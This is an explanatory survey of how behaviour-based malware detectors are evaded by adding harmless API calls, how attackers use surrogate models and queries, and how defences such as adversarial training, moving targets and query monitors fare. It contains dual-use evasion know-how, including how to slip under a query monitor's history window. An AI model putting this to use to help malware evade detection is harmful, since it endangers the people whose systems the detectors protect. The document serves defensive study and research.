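# Evasion of behaviour-based malware detectors by small changes in program activity, and adversarial training as a defence

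## How behaviour-based malware detectors work and what it means to evade one

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, locking files for ransom or giving an outsider control of a computer. A behaviour-based malware detector is a machine-learning model that labels a program malicious or benign from what the program does when it runs, such as the files it opens and the processes it starts. Attackers can sometimes get malware past the detector by adding a little harmless activity, which changes the record of the program's behaviour but not the damage it does. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter malware in the same way and train the model to label the altered versions malicious. How well the attack or the defence works depends a good deal on how the detector turns a program's activity into a label.

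### Why detectors look at behaviour

Static analysis, which means inspecting a file without running it, is the least resource-intensive way to check a program. A scanner can search the file for a signature, a short sequence of bytes that analysts have picked out of known malware, or a model can score properties of the file such as its headers, text strings and imported functions. Neither method works well when the outward form of malware keeps changing, as it constantly does. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, according to *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026).

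Packing is the main way to change a program's form easily. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores the original in memory when the program starts, so a static scanner can examine little beyond the wrapper. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined files that a security vendor had collected from customers over three years. At least 75% of the malware was packed, but so was up to half of the benign software, since legitimate companies pack their products to protect intellectual property. Packing alone therefore doesn't show that a program is malicious, though many scanners treat it as proof. When the researchers used a commercial packer on 613 ordinary Windows system programs, more than ten antivirus engines flagged 564 of them as malicious.

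Static models can still learn something from packed code, because most packers leave some residue of the original file. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on this residue with fairly low error. But it failed on packers missing from its training data, wrongly flagging 44% to 83% of benign programs for three of them. It could not distinguish malware from benign software at all when a packer encrypted the whole program.

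Packing doesn't change a program's behaviour, so packed ransomware still has to encrypt the victim's files. Saul and colleagues argue for analysing behaviour because attackers can rewrite the file at will, but find it much harder to change what the malware does and still get the effect they want. Evasion research tests this premise. It surely holds for the harmful actions themselves, but a detector's input also includes everything else the program did, which the attacker can change more freely.

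Behavioural analysis takes more work than static analysis because it requires running the program. Runs in an isolated test machine are typically short, and *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) points out that they can miss actions that need a particular trigger. Commercial products usually try static checks first and use behavioural analysis only for programs those checks can't classify.

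### From a running program to a verdict

When an unknown Windows program arrives as an e-mail attachment, the first step in behaviour-based detection is to run it. It can run in a sandbox, which is an isolated machine set up to record what programs do, or on an endpoint, which is the computer of the person who clicked on the attachment. The two settings produce rather different records of the same program.

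Monitoring software then records the program's actions in a behavioural trace. These actions might include opening a file, editing the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings), starting another process or contacting a server. Many traces list individual API calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system. In an example from *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences* (Qu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a program asks Windows for the memory address of a function that derives encryption keys. The trace entry contains the name of the call and five arguments, including the names of the library and the function and two memory addresses. Both ransomware and a backup program might make this request. Few calls are enough on their own to identify a program as malware, so detectors look at combinations of them.

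A model cannot read a text log directly, so the third step turns the trace into features, which are numbers or tokens (entries from a fixed vocabulary). Qu and colleagues encode each call as a row of 132 numbers. Thirty-two represent the call's name, and calls that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. Another 64 represent four kinds of text argument (file paths, library names, registry keys and web addresses), 16 represent integers and 20 represent memory addresses. For the text arguments, they count runs of three to five characters and compare the counts, so two nearly identical file paths get similar numbers.

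In the fourth step, the model maps the features *x* to a score *s*(*x*), which estimates the probability that the program is malware. In the last step, the detector labels the program malicious if *s*(*x*) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. Malware evades the detector if its score is below τ by any amount.

Designs differ mostly in the third and fourth steps. The simplest representation is a table of how often the program made each kind of call. These counts discard order, so many detectors instead count n-grams, short runs of consecutive calls, which preserve a little of the order. Sequence models take the calls in order. Qu and colleagues compared three kinds of neural network on the same sequences: a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns; an LSTM, which processes the calls one at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones; and a transformer, which relates every position to every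 other. The convolutional network did best throughout, and expert-designed features generally worked better than treating the log as plain text, especially when training data was scarce. However, the models often relied on memory addresses and similar values that change from one run to the next.

A program's activity can also be represented as a graph, with calls or system objects as nodes and their relations as links. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) cites graph detectors with accuracies of up to 98.86%, but argues that they usually treat all nodes alike and so ignore the difference between a process, a file and a network address.

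The richest input is the structured sandbox report, a file that lists processes, files, registry edits and network traffic under separate headings. In *Nebula*, Trizna and Roli (2023) built a transformer for such reports and tested it on data from three analysis platforms. Saul and colleagues instead had a large language model, Gemini 3 Pro, study the reports of 4,307 malware samples and write 13,998 detection rules. They discarded every rule that matched any of 7,006 benign programs or failed for technical reasons, then sorted the remaining 8,648 into groups that describe the same behaviour. The system labels a new program benign if no rule matches it and malicious if more than six groups match. If one to six groups match, the language model examines the program's report.

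The choice of model made little difference on sandbox data in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024). Kaya, Chen and colleagues trained three models on traces from one sandbox: an n-gram model, one combining convolution with attention (the mechanism inside transformers), and a pure attention model. On later samples from the same sandbox, the models caught 95.0%, 94.2% and 93.2% of malware respectively, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of benign programs.

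### False alarms and the threshold

The true-positive rate is the share of malware that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign programs that it wrongly flags. The two need to be reported together, since a detector that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold τ catches more malware but also flags more benign programs. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate, commonly at 1%, and report the resulting true-positive rate. At that setting, random guessing would give a true-positive rate of 1%.

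A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. But suppose an organisation's computers run 10,000 benign programs a day. The detector then raises 100 false alarms daily. Suppose also that ten malicious programs arrive on the same day and the detector catches 95% of them, or 9.5 on average. Of roughly 110 alarms, fewer than one in eleven is real. In general, if a fraction *p* of all programs is malicious, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

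P(malware | alarm) = *p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, and even a perfect true-positive rate barely helps.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how low the false-alarm rate must be for systems that search computer logs for break-ins. The calculation assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if the system detects every intrusion, the false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and two genuine ones, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off." Axelsson had no data on how security staff react and relied on studies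 of operators in power stations and factories, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before that point.

This is why a defender cannot counter evasion just by lowering the threshold τ. Suppose a lower τ raised the detection rate in the example above from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%. The organisation would catch one more malicious program every two or three days but get 400 more false alarms a day. Saul and colleagues had the same problem when they had Gemini judge 1,000 sandbox reports directly. It caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the benign programs, which they considered too many for practical use. One false alarm was a properly signed program that had changed the computer's internet proxy settings. That looks suspicious, but 2.3% of their benign samples matched a rule written for this behaviour. Their finished system, which adds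 a static model and takes a majority vote, reduced the false-positive rate to 0.03%.

### The first mimicry attacks

The idea of hiding an attack inside normal-looking activity predates the detectors described above. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied pH, a program that learned which runs of six consecutive system calls (requests to the core of the operating system) an application normally makes and reacted to unfamiliar ones. They asked whether an intruder who knew how pH worked could do the same harm using only familiar runs, and called this a mimicry attack. They trained pH on two days of normal activity by a file server, confirmed that it detected a published exploit, and then found a variant with a similarly harmful effect that produced no unfamiliar runs. They acknowledged most of the limits of this evidence. They checked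 only the sequence of calls, never built or ran a working attack, and tried one exploit against one application on one operating system. Their advice to designers still applies. They recommended monitoring the arguments of calls and whether the calls fail, keeping the model of normal behaviour as tight as possible, and publishing an analysis of evasion with every new detector.

### What counts as an adversarial example

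pH learned only what was normal. Today's detectors learn from labelled examples of malware and benign software, and for such models researchers speak of adversarial examples. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024), in *Tarallo*, give a definition that suits behavioural detectors. Let *E* be the set of executable programs and *F* the set of all inputs that the model could receive. A feature map *g* takes each program *e* in *E* to a point *g*(*e*) in *F*; for a behavioural detector, *g* covers the running, the recording and the encoding. A model *M* takes each point in *F* to one of two labels, malware or benign. Now take a malicious program *e* that the detector gets right, so that *M*(*g*(*e*)) = malware. An adversarial example is a changed input *g*(*e*) + δ for which *M*(*g*(*e*) + δ) = benign, although the true label is still malware. Malware that the detector would have missed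 anyway does not qualify.

Most of the theory comes from research on images, where the input is a list of pixel values and δ changes them slightly. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, describe how images and programs differ. Any pixel value can go up or down a little and the result is still an image. Researchers usually require the total change to stay below some small bound ε, so that a person doesn't notice it. In a program, changing one byte can stop it from running, and the changed program must also keep its malicious function to be useful to the attacker. Attackers therefore mostly add activity and leave the existing actions alone, because removing a call may remove something the malware needs.

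In another respect, the attacker has more freedom than with images. Nobody compares the altered program's trace with the original, so the two need not look alike. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that limiting the size of δ therefore matters less for software. Adding many extra calls may still look odd or interfere with what the malware is supposed to do, but these practical concerns don't give a natural value for ε. This is a problem for defenders, because protecting everything within a small distance of a known sample has a much less clear meaning for programs than for images.

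### Feature space and problem space

In the definition above, δ changes the model's input, but an attacker has to change the program itself. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of model inputs the feature space. Much of the disagreement over how serious evasion is arises because some experiments were done in the problem space and others in the feature space.

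A program's features are easy to compute by running it and encoding the trace, but it is hard to construct a program from a given set of features because the feature map has no inverse. Two quite different programs can have identical call counts, and many points in feature space match no program at all. For example, a feature vector might count a thousand file reads for a program that never opens a file or receives an open one from elsewhere. No working program could produce those counts, but the model would still score them. An experiment that edits feature vectors may therefore appear to evade a detector with inputs that no attacker could send.

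Even when a suitable program exists, it rarely lands exactly where the attacker aimed. A new call needs valid arguments and perhaps a library that the program did not load before, and these show up in the trace as well. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features and write them as η, so that the changed program *e*′ has the features

*g*(*e*′) = *g*(*e*) + δ + η

The attacker chooses δ but usually cannot work out η in advance, and η can raise or lower the score. Digregorio and colleagues stress that, for behavioural detectors, *g*(*e*) can also change from run to run because the same program may behave differently each time.

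To make attacks comparable, Pierazzi and colleagues ask researchers to state which changes the attacker can make, which behaviour must survive, whether the result would look like a normal program to an analyst, and whether simple clean-up, such as removing actions that have no effect, would undo the attack. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so in practice researchers run tests to check that the required behaviour survives, and "functionality-preserving" means that the program passed them.

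Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack with a real program is possible only if an attack in feature space exists under the constraints that real programs impose. The reverse does not hold, so a successful feature-space attack shows a weakness in the model that a real attacker may not be able to exploit. The theorem is useful to defenders because if no permitted change to the features evades the detector, no real program that those changes describe can evade it either.

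### What the attacker knows

Results also depend on how much the attacker knows. A guide to attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute (NIST, 2025) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. At one extreme, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design and settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to find out how a detector performs in the worst case. A fair test of a defence also assumes that the attacker knows about the defence, and researchers call an attack designed with that knowledge an adaptive attack. At the other extreme, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs.

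Gray-box covers everything between white-box and black-box. In security research, it often means that the attacker knows which features the detector uses but not the model. Because this range is wide, Park and Yener insist that each study define its own version, and the labels vary between papers. Digregorio and colleagues call one of their settings black-box, although the attacker knows that the target works on sequences of API calls. That setting is closer to gray-box by the institute's definitions.

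A query is one submission to the detector. Some detectors return a score, which lets the attacker see whether a change helped even when the label stays the same, while others return only the label. Queries take time and may attract attention, so researchers count them.

An attacker who wants to avoid querying the target can train a surrogate, a stand-in model meant to imitate it. The attacker knows everything about the surrogate, so can use white-box methods on it, and hopes that whatever evades the surrogate will also evade the target. This carry-over, called transfer, happens because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. NIST cites research that traces the strength of transfer to the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

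Most experiments measure evasion by the attack success rate, the share of attacked malware samples that the model labels benign. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware, and an attacker alters every caught sample and succeeds with 60% of them. The detector's true-positive rate then falls to 38%. Its false-positive rate doesn't change, because it is measured on benign programs that nobody altered.

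## Laboratory tests of gray-box probing

A gray-box attacker knows part of how a detector works and has to guess or discover the rest. The attacker can build a surrogate model of the detector and use it to work out which added actions should help a program evade detection, or can probe the detector itself by submitting altered programs and seeing how its verdicts change. Researchers tried both methods on behavioural detectors between 2017 and 2020, and their results depended heavily on what they assumed the attacker knew.

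### What a gray-box attacker knows

In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019), Huang, Verma and colleagues tested a detector owned by their employer, the security company McAfee. Their gray-box attacker knows which features the detector uses but does not have the model or its training data.

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, assume an attacker with similar knowledge. The attacker knows which API calls the detector records and how it encodes them, and can also submit inputs and see the verdicts. The researchers call this setting black-box, but it is gray-box by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definitions.

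In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the detector's training data, and so knows how common each feature is in benign programs, but doesn't know the model's design or settings. They compare this situation to a leak. Their black-box attacker sees only the detector's verdicts and has a rough idea of what kind of features it extracts.

Definitions of a gray-box attacker differ on whether the attacker has access to the training data. They also can't be ranked from weak to strong, since McAfee's attacker knows the exact features but submits no queries, while Rashid and Such's black-box attacker knows much less but can submit hundreds. A lower gray-box success rate in a later paper may therefore mean only that the attacker knew less.

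Attackers often don't need inside information to know which features a detector uses. Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues (2018), in an early version of a paper on attacks that need few queries, point out that vendors usually publish the type of feature their products use. By their account, an attacker who assumes that too many calls are monitored will add some that the detector ignores, but will still evade it about as often.

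### Why a surrogate can work

For a small change δ to the features, a model's score changes by roughly

*s*(*x* + δ) − *s*(*x*) ≈ *g*₁δ₁ + *g*₂δ₂ + … + *g*ₙδₙ

where *g*ᵢ is the rate at which the score rises as feature *i* rises. If the features are call counts and the attacker can only add calls, no δᵢ is negative. The score then falls only through features with a negative *g*ᵢ, that is, through activity that the model associates with benign software.

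A white-box attacker can compute every rate *g*ᵢ, while an attacker without the model computes them on a surrogate. Transfer works when the rates in the two models are similar enough. If benign programs make some call far more often than malware does, almost any model trained on such data will give a program a lower score for making that call. The two models can produce different scores, as long as the same additions lower the score in both. This suggests that transfer should weaken when the surrogate is trained on very different data or represents the same activity differently.

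### McAfee's test of its own detector

The McAfee detector used 491 features, each based on how often a program made one kind of API call while it ran. The call logs came from four versions of Windows, and Huang and colleagues scaled the counts to values between 0 and 1. The target was a four-layer neural network that McAfee had trained on millions of samples. For the attack, Huang and colleagues took 28,874 malware samples from VirusTotal, an online service that scans files with dozens of security products. They allowed only the addition of API calls, so that the malware's own calls stayed in place. Except in one live test, they altered feature vectors rather than the programs themselves.

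An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut the detection rate to 0.099 by changing 12 of the 491 features, each by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector classified 26,015 of the 28,874 samples as benign.

For the gray-box attack, Huang and colleagues trained a five-layer surrogate model using the same 491 features as the real detector. They altered the malware to evade the surrogate, then tested the altered samples on the real detector. Changing two features reduced the real detector's detection rate to 0.147, leaving 24,630 samples undetected.

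In another version, the attacker knew that the features were API calls but not how the detector turned them into numbers. The surrogate therefore recorded only whether each call appeared. The surrogate's detection rate fell steeply as the attacker added calls, but the target still detected 69.5% of the malware.

The gap between 0.147 and 0.695 is the paper's most useful result for a defender. It probably arises because the two encodings measure the size of a change differently. If a program already makes a certain call five times, a sixth raises the target's count but makes no difference to a surrogate that records only presence. The first use of a new call changes the surrogate's feature from 0 to 1, its full range, but may be a tiny step on the target's scale. Additions that seem decisive on the surrogate can therefore have almost no effect on the target. However, this result comes from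 a single wrong guess about the encoding, and a persistent attacker could try others.

The miss rates that Huang and colleagues report include malware the detector would have missed without any changes. They give no starting rate for the full set of 28,874 samples, but in a separate test of defences the unprotected detector caught 88.3% of unaltered malware. If that rate also held here, the attack success rate among samples the detector originally caught would be about 89% with full knowledge, 83% with known features and 21% with unknown encoding. The ranking is the same, but the last attack looks a good deal weaker than its 30% miss rate suggests.

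The main results for full knowledge and for known features come from changing 12 features in one case and two in the other, so they can't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the gray-box attack is less effective because the attacker knows less. Their definition of the gray-box attack denies the attacker the training data, but the surrogate's 57,170 training samples appear to be a subset of the data that McAfee Labs had collected for the target. An outsider would have to gather other programs, and the attack might then transfer less well.

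Huang and colleagues also measured how far the altered samples lay from ordinary ones in feature space. The altered samples stayed closest to the original malware and were further from benign programs than the original malware was. The attack had therefore moved malware into regions that the model labels benign although no benign program is nearby. A model classifies every point in feature space, including large regions with no training examples, where its output can be more or less accidental. They took this as a hint for defence, and of the four defences they tried, adversarial training gave the best balance between catching altered malware and not flagging benign programs.

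### Why random additions failed

Huang and colleagues also added features at random, and the detection rate didn't fall. Some additions raise the score and others lower it, so by the approximation above they largely cancel out. An attacker who knows the rates *g*ᵢ adds only the features that lower the score most.

The difference is large even in a simple model. Suppose the 491 rates are spread around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the attacker raises 12 features by 0.1 each. Choosing the features at random would typically move the score by about 0.35σ, up or down. Choosing the 12 most helpful features would lower it by about 2.8σ, eight times as much. Real networks aren't this simple, but the example shows how a model can be robust to a great deal of random noise and still be vulnerable to a few well-chosen changes, so a developer who tests a detector with random noise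 learns very little about how well it resists an attacker.

Random additions do better when the attacker can keep adding calls until the detector changes its verdict. Rosenberg and colleagues tested such an attack in 2017 and found that random changes evaded one of their neural networks in 50.29% of cases, compared with 95.66% for chosen changes.

### One program in a live test

The live test used the source code of one program that the McAfee detector classified as malware with 98.43% confidence. Huang and colleagues used the surrogate to choose one kind of API call, and a security researcher wrote it into the source. The detector's confidence fell to 88.88% when the call was added once and to 0% when it was added eight times.

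The drop from 88.88% to 0% is about what one would expect from a model that adds up evidence. Such models work with something like the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the reported confidence. The first addition moved the log-odds from about 4.1 to 2.1. If each of the eight additions had the same effect, the log-odds would end at about −12.3, a confidence of roughly four in a million.

The trace still contained all of the program's original calls, but the model had learned to treat the added call as evidence of harmlessness, and enough of these calls outweighed everything else. A human analyst wouldn't discount the original calls, because a program that encrypts someone's files is just as harmful if it also does something ordinary. The weakness arises because the model learns which activity is associated with benign software in the training data, and malware can do the same things.

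A test on one program cannot give a success rate, though, and nothing indicates how typical this program was. The test does show that, in at least one case, changing actual source code had the effect that the feature-space results predict. Huang and colleagues report the detector's scores but no separate check that the rebuilt program still did its harm. They also tested only the neural network, and the rest of McAfee's product might have caught the program. Digregorio and colleagues later examined whether altered programs still evade detection when they are run again.

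### Surrogates against many kinds of model

Rosenberg and colleagues trained 14 detectors of their own because, unlike McAfee's researchers, they had no commercial model to attack. Vendors of behavioural detectors offered no trial versions. They ran 500,000 Windows files, half of them malicious, for two minutes each in a sandbox and recorded 314 types of API call. The detectors read each trace in windows of 140 calls and labelled the program malicious if any window looked malicious. Their false-positive rates were between 0.5% and 1%.

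The attacker used one kind of surrogate throughout, a small recurrent network similar to an LSTM. The attack success rate was at least 93% against all ten neural networks and reached 99.99% against an LSTM. It was 99.44% against a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The rate was lower against three simpler designs, at 70.90% for a support vector machine, 69.73% for logistic regression and 71.45% for gradient-boosted trees. In successful attacks, the added calls made up less than 0.1% of the trace on average.

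Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the greater difference between these models and the surrogate. That fits the theory of transfer, but some of the three designs' resistance may then depend on the attacker's choice of surrogate. They were also the least accurate of the 14 detectors when not under attack, at 86% to 91% against 98.26% for the LSTM, so a defender who chose one for its extra resistance would give up accuracy in ordinary detection.

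The attacker used the surrogate to choose which calls to add, but also queried the target along the way and stopped only when it classified the sample as benign, so these rates don't measure transfer alone. McAfee's altered samples each got one attempt. This difference, along with differences in data, features and models, may help explain why Rosenberg and colleagues report much higher rates.

They also tested an attacker who assumed the wrong window length, 100 calls instead of 140. Success against the LSTM fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, whereas McAfee's attacker lost most of the attack's effect by not knowing the encoding. A defender who wants to keep some details secret should find out which ones affect the attacker's success.

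An attack can fail much more often if the attacker doesn't know about one of the detector's types of input. In the 2018 version of their later paper, Rosenberg and colleagues attacked a hybrid detector that used both API calls and the readable text strings inside the file. Changing only the calls evaded it in 23.76% of cases, compared with 89.67% for a detector that used calls alone. Changing only the strings worked in 28.25% of cases. Changing both raised the success rate to 90.06%, so the combination gave hardly any protection against an attacker who knew about both inputs.

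In 2002, Wagner and Soto advised designers to monitor the arguments of calls as well as their names. Rosenberg and colleagues attacked a detector that did this and still succeeded in 73.62% of cases. They had halved the number of calls the attacker could add, so the figure doesn't show how much monitoring arguments helped the detector.

### What an attacker learns from scores and labels

Building a surrogate takes many queries if the attacker uses the target to label the training data. The 2017 attack needed an average of 2,258 queries against the LSTM, and nearly all of them seem to have gone into building the surrogate. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (2020), Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues altered the malware's calls and text strings without a surrogate, using the target's outputs to guide the changes. Their attack succeeded in about 98%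 of cases when the detector returned its confidence score and in 64% when it returned only the label.

If the detector returns only labels, the attacker sees "malicious" after every attempt until one crosses the threshold, and so cannot tell whether earlier changes were bringing the program closer to it.

This is a good reason not to show scores to anyone who can submit files, but it is hard to say how much hiding them protects the defender. In the 2018 version, Rosenberg and colleagues reported 88% for labels alone, with up to 200 queries per sample. The two versions' results shouldn't be pooled, since the method or the test may have changed in between. The earlier version has a more detailed comparison, shown below for the LSTM, in which the attacker added either random calls or calls that imitated the patterns of benign programs.

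| What the attacker sees | Kind of calls added | Success with 100 queries | Success with 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Random | 69.28% | 79.71% |
| Label only | Random | 39.49% | 42.25% |
| Score | Imitating benign programs | 84.77% | 97.53% |
| Label only | Imitating benign programs | 82.21% | 87.96% |

Hiding the score roughly halved the attacker's success when the additions were random. When the additions imitated benign programs, hiding the score made little difference at 100 queries and a difference of about ten percentage points at 200. The score is therefore most useful to an attacker who doesn't know what to add. An attacker who knows what benign activity looks like, which is fairly easy to find out, can do fairly well without it.

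Rosenberg and colleagues also explain why adding calls works even though the malicious ones are still there. In a recurrent network, the effect of each call depends on its context, so changing the surrounding calls changes how the network interprets the malicious ones. Linear models depend more on the calls themselves, and they were harder to evade. The researchers suggest that random additions worked less well because developers train neural networks to tolerate noise.

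Hiding scores doesn't protect against a surrogate that the attacker trains on other data, and it doesn't limit the number of attempts. Two other kinds of defence try to make those attempts less useful, one by changing the model and the other by detecting that someone is probing it.

### Changing the model

The first of these ideas is older than the experiments above. At the 2015 Black Hat security conference, Klein and Peters of the security vendor BluVector argued in *Defeating Machine Learning* that vendors make probing too easy by shipping the same model to every customer. An attacker who obtains a copy can test malware against it in private until some gets past it, and that malware will get past every other customer's copy too. They proposed a "moving defense" in which each customer's model differs because it retrains partly on the customer's own data.

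Their detector classified Windows program files, apparently using static features. They trained a base model on 20,000 benign and 20,000 malicious files, then made ten local versions, each with 1,000 extra benign files of a kind that the base model had wrongly flagged. On general test data, the local versions were about as accurate as the base model. Their false-positive rate averaged 2.3%, compared with 2.1% for the base model, and their false-negative rate averaged 3.2%, compared with 3.3%. On the local benign files, the false-positive rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. Any two local versions shared about 46% of their mistakes.

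Klein and Peters present the 46% as evidence of diversity, and a file that fools one model does often fail against another. But two models with error rates of around 3% would share only a few percent of their mistakes if they erred independently. With an overlap of nearly half, an attacker who fools one customer's model has a decent chance of fooling the next customer's. The 46% also comes from ordinary mistakes, and mistakes that an attacker deliberately provokes may overlap to a greater or lesser extent. Klein and Peters demonstrated malware that beat the base model and then tried it on four local versions, but they published no evasion rate.

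Later researchers developed the idea into several systems called moving target defences. Some regenerate their models periodically, and others choose among several models for each query. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, compared four of these defences on one set of Windows malware and two of Android malware. All the features were static, such as the permissions an app requests or the API calls a program file refers to, and the attacks took place in feature space.

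The defences mostly failed. In the black-box setting, where the attacker first had to query the system to train surrogates, the evasion rate averaged 56% on DREBIN and 50.3% on AndroZoo, both Android sets, and 12.9% on the Windows set. The strongest attack, which used several different kinds of surrogate, peaked at 96.3%, 96.1% and 42.3% respectively. These rates count only altered samples that had already fooled surrogates, so they are higher than a success rate over all attempts would be. The Windows attacker could only add features, as in most behavioural experiments, while the Android attacker could also remove some. Rashid and Such think this explains much of the difference between the platforms.

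Direct queries worked even better, although the systems returned only labels. Averaged over all the defences tested, including some static ones, the evasion rate was 72% and 90.3% on the Android sets and 69% on the Windows set. Morphence, one of the four systems, replaces its models after a fixed number of queries. It had resisted surrogate-model attacks very well on the Windows data but was vulnerable to direct queries.

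Rashid and Such submitted each successful sample 100 times to see whether the changing system would eventually catch it. Three of the four moving targets never did. Their new models had the same weaknesses as the old ones, as one would expect when a system makes its models by slightly varying a single network. The fourth, StratDef, combines dissimilar models. It stopped more than 99% of the surrogate attacks on AndroZoo and caught many successful samples on a later attempt, though on DREBIN they still got through 95% of the time.

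Changing the model therefore helps only if the replacement makes different mistakes. This is close to what Klein and Peters had in mind. The 2023 tests don't directly refute their proposal, because all four systems used the same training set, whereas Klein and Peters wanted the differences to come from each customer's own data.

### Watching for suspicious queries

The other defence monitors queries and leaves the model unchanged. Someone who probes a detector usually submits many versions of the same program, which ordinary customers have little reason to do. Researchers had already built such monitors for image classifiers, where an attacker's successive queries tend to be nearly identical pictures. Rashid and Such tested three of these on malware detectors in 2023 and then built MalProtect, a monitor designed for malware. They used the same three static datasets as in their study of moving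 targets.

MalProtect keeps the most recent 10,000 queries from all users together, so an attacker gains nothing by opening several accounts. It gives each new query a set of scores. One measures how close the query is to an earlier one:

*S*₁ = (*D* − *d*) / *D*

Here *d* is the number of features in which the new query differs from the most similar earlier query, and *D* is the average difference between two programs in the training data. If programs differ in 50 features on average and the new query differs from an earlier one in only two, *S*₁ is 0.96, which is suspicious.

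An attacker could avoid a high *S*₁ by adding many irrelevant features at once. MalProtect therefore also counts the features that two queries share, since the core of the malware has to stay the same, and checks whether the new query has unusually many features in total. Another test uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar kinds of program well and unusual combinations of features badly, so a large error suggests an attack. A small model combines all the scores. If it detects an attack, MalProtect answers "malware" to the query, which gives the attacker no useful information and does not reveal the monitoring.

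Without a monitor, gray-box query attacks fooled many of the underlying detectors every time, usually with 100 queries or fewer. One of those detectors had been adversarially trained. The three older monitors let through between 19% and 71% of attacks on average, depending on the monitor and the dataset. They looked for small, gradual changes like those made to images, but a feature in these datasets is either present or absent, and each change is comparatively large. PRADA had the best average of the three, 19.3% on the Windows data, but it also flagged many benign programs. MalProtect let through an average of 5% to 13% of attacks in its better configuration, typically recognised an attack within about six queries, and added few false alarms. Its decisions depended most on the reconstruction error and relatively little on similarity between queries.

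Rashid and Such also tried an adaptive attack by someone who knows exactly how MalProtect works, and it did no better than the ordinary attack. However, they ran it only on the Android data, because it relied on removing features as well as adding them. The designers of a defence also don't always find the best way around it. The underlying detectors included two moving-target defences, Morphence and StratDef, so the experiment also shows that a monitor can make up for some of what those systems lack.

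A history of 10,000 queries could be too short in practice. Microsoft's 4.5 million new malware files a day would fill it in just over three minutes, and a patient attacker could wait that long between queries. The autoencoder would still work, because it compares each query with the training data instead of the history. A longer history takes little storage, but the time for each check, about half a second at 10,000 queries, grows in proportion to the history's length. Rashid and Such left for future work the question of how much history a monitor needs.

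None of these tests of monitors and moving targets used behavioural traces, which would probably give different results. Because traces vary from run to run, a monitor may fail to match two identical submissions, or may mistake ordinary variation for probing. Each query also takes longer when the detector has to run the program first. At two minutes per run, as in Rosenberg and colleagues' sandbox, the roughly 143 queries per sample that their label-only attack needed would take almost five hours one after another, and the 2,258 of the surrogate attack would take more than three days. This gives a monitor on a vendor's server more time to react, but it doesn't help if the attacker has a private copy of the detector, as Klein and Peters assumed, because the vendor then never sees the queries.

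## Tests in which the altered program is run again

Most laboratory attacks on behavioural detectors edit the record of a program's activity and then run the detector on the edited record. A real attacker has to send a program, and the detector classifies what that program does when it next runs. That run may differ so much from the recorded one that the attacker's additions no longer help, or the additions may break the program. Success rates on edited records therefore tend to overstate the threat.

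### Why the next run differs

Malware often behaves differently from one run to the next, even on the same machine. Digregorio and colleagues list several causes, including the state of the network, the order in which the operating system schedules a program's threads, and the malware's own random choices or dormant periods. Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti ran samples repeatedly in the same sandbox for *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (2011). About one in four made lasting changes to the system, for example to its files or registry, that differed between runs. Some of the variation came from Windows itself.

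Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (*When Malware Changed Its Mind*, 2021) studied traces that an antivirus company had collected from customers' computers. When a benign program ran again on the same computer in a later week, it usually used the same file names and registry values. At least half of the malware reused none of its earlier names or values. The number of actions changed less. A week later, malware left out about six of its earlier actions on average, while the average trace in the study contained about 150. Behaviour differs more between computers than between runs on the same computer, partly because users trigger activity that a sandbox never does. Kaya and colleagues found this with a game launcher.

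How much this hinders an attacker depends on the detector's input. A new file name does not affect a model that only counts calls. A sequence model is more sensitive, because one extra call near the start of a trace shifts the position of every later call. The detectors in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* flagged a program if any window of its trace looked malicious, so the attacker's changes had to work in every window. If a trace has 50 windows, each with an independent 99% chance of still looking benign in a new run, the program evades detection in 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of runs.

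### When the additions break the program

Adding an action to a feature vector can't break the program, because the program isn't run again. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an attack by Hu and Tan that inserted generated calls into a recorded sequence. One of the added calls could be the one that ends a program, which would stop the malware before it finished its work. The survey calls the attack infeasible in practice for this reason.

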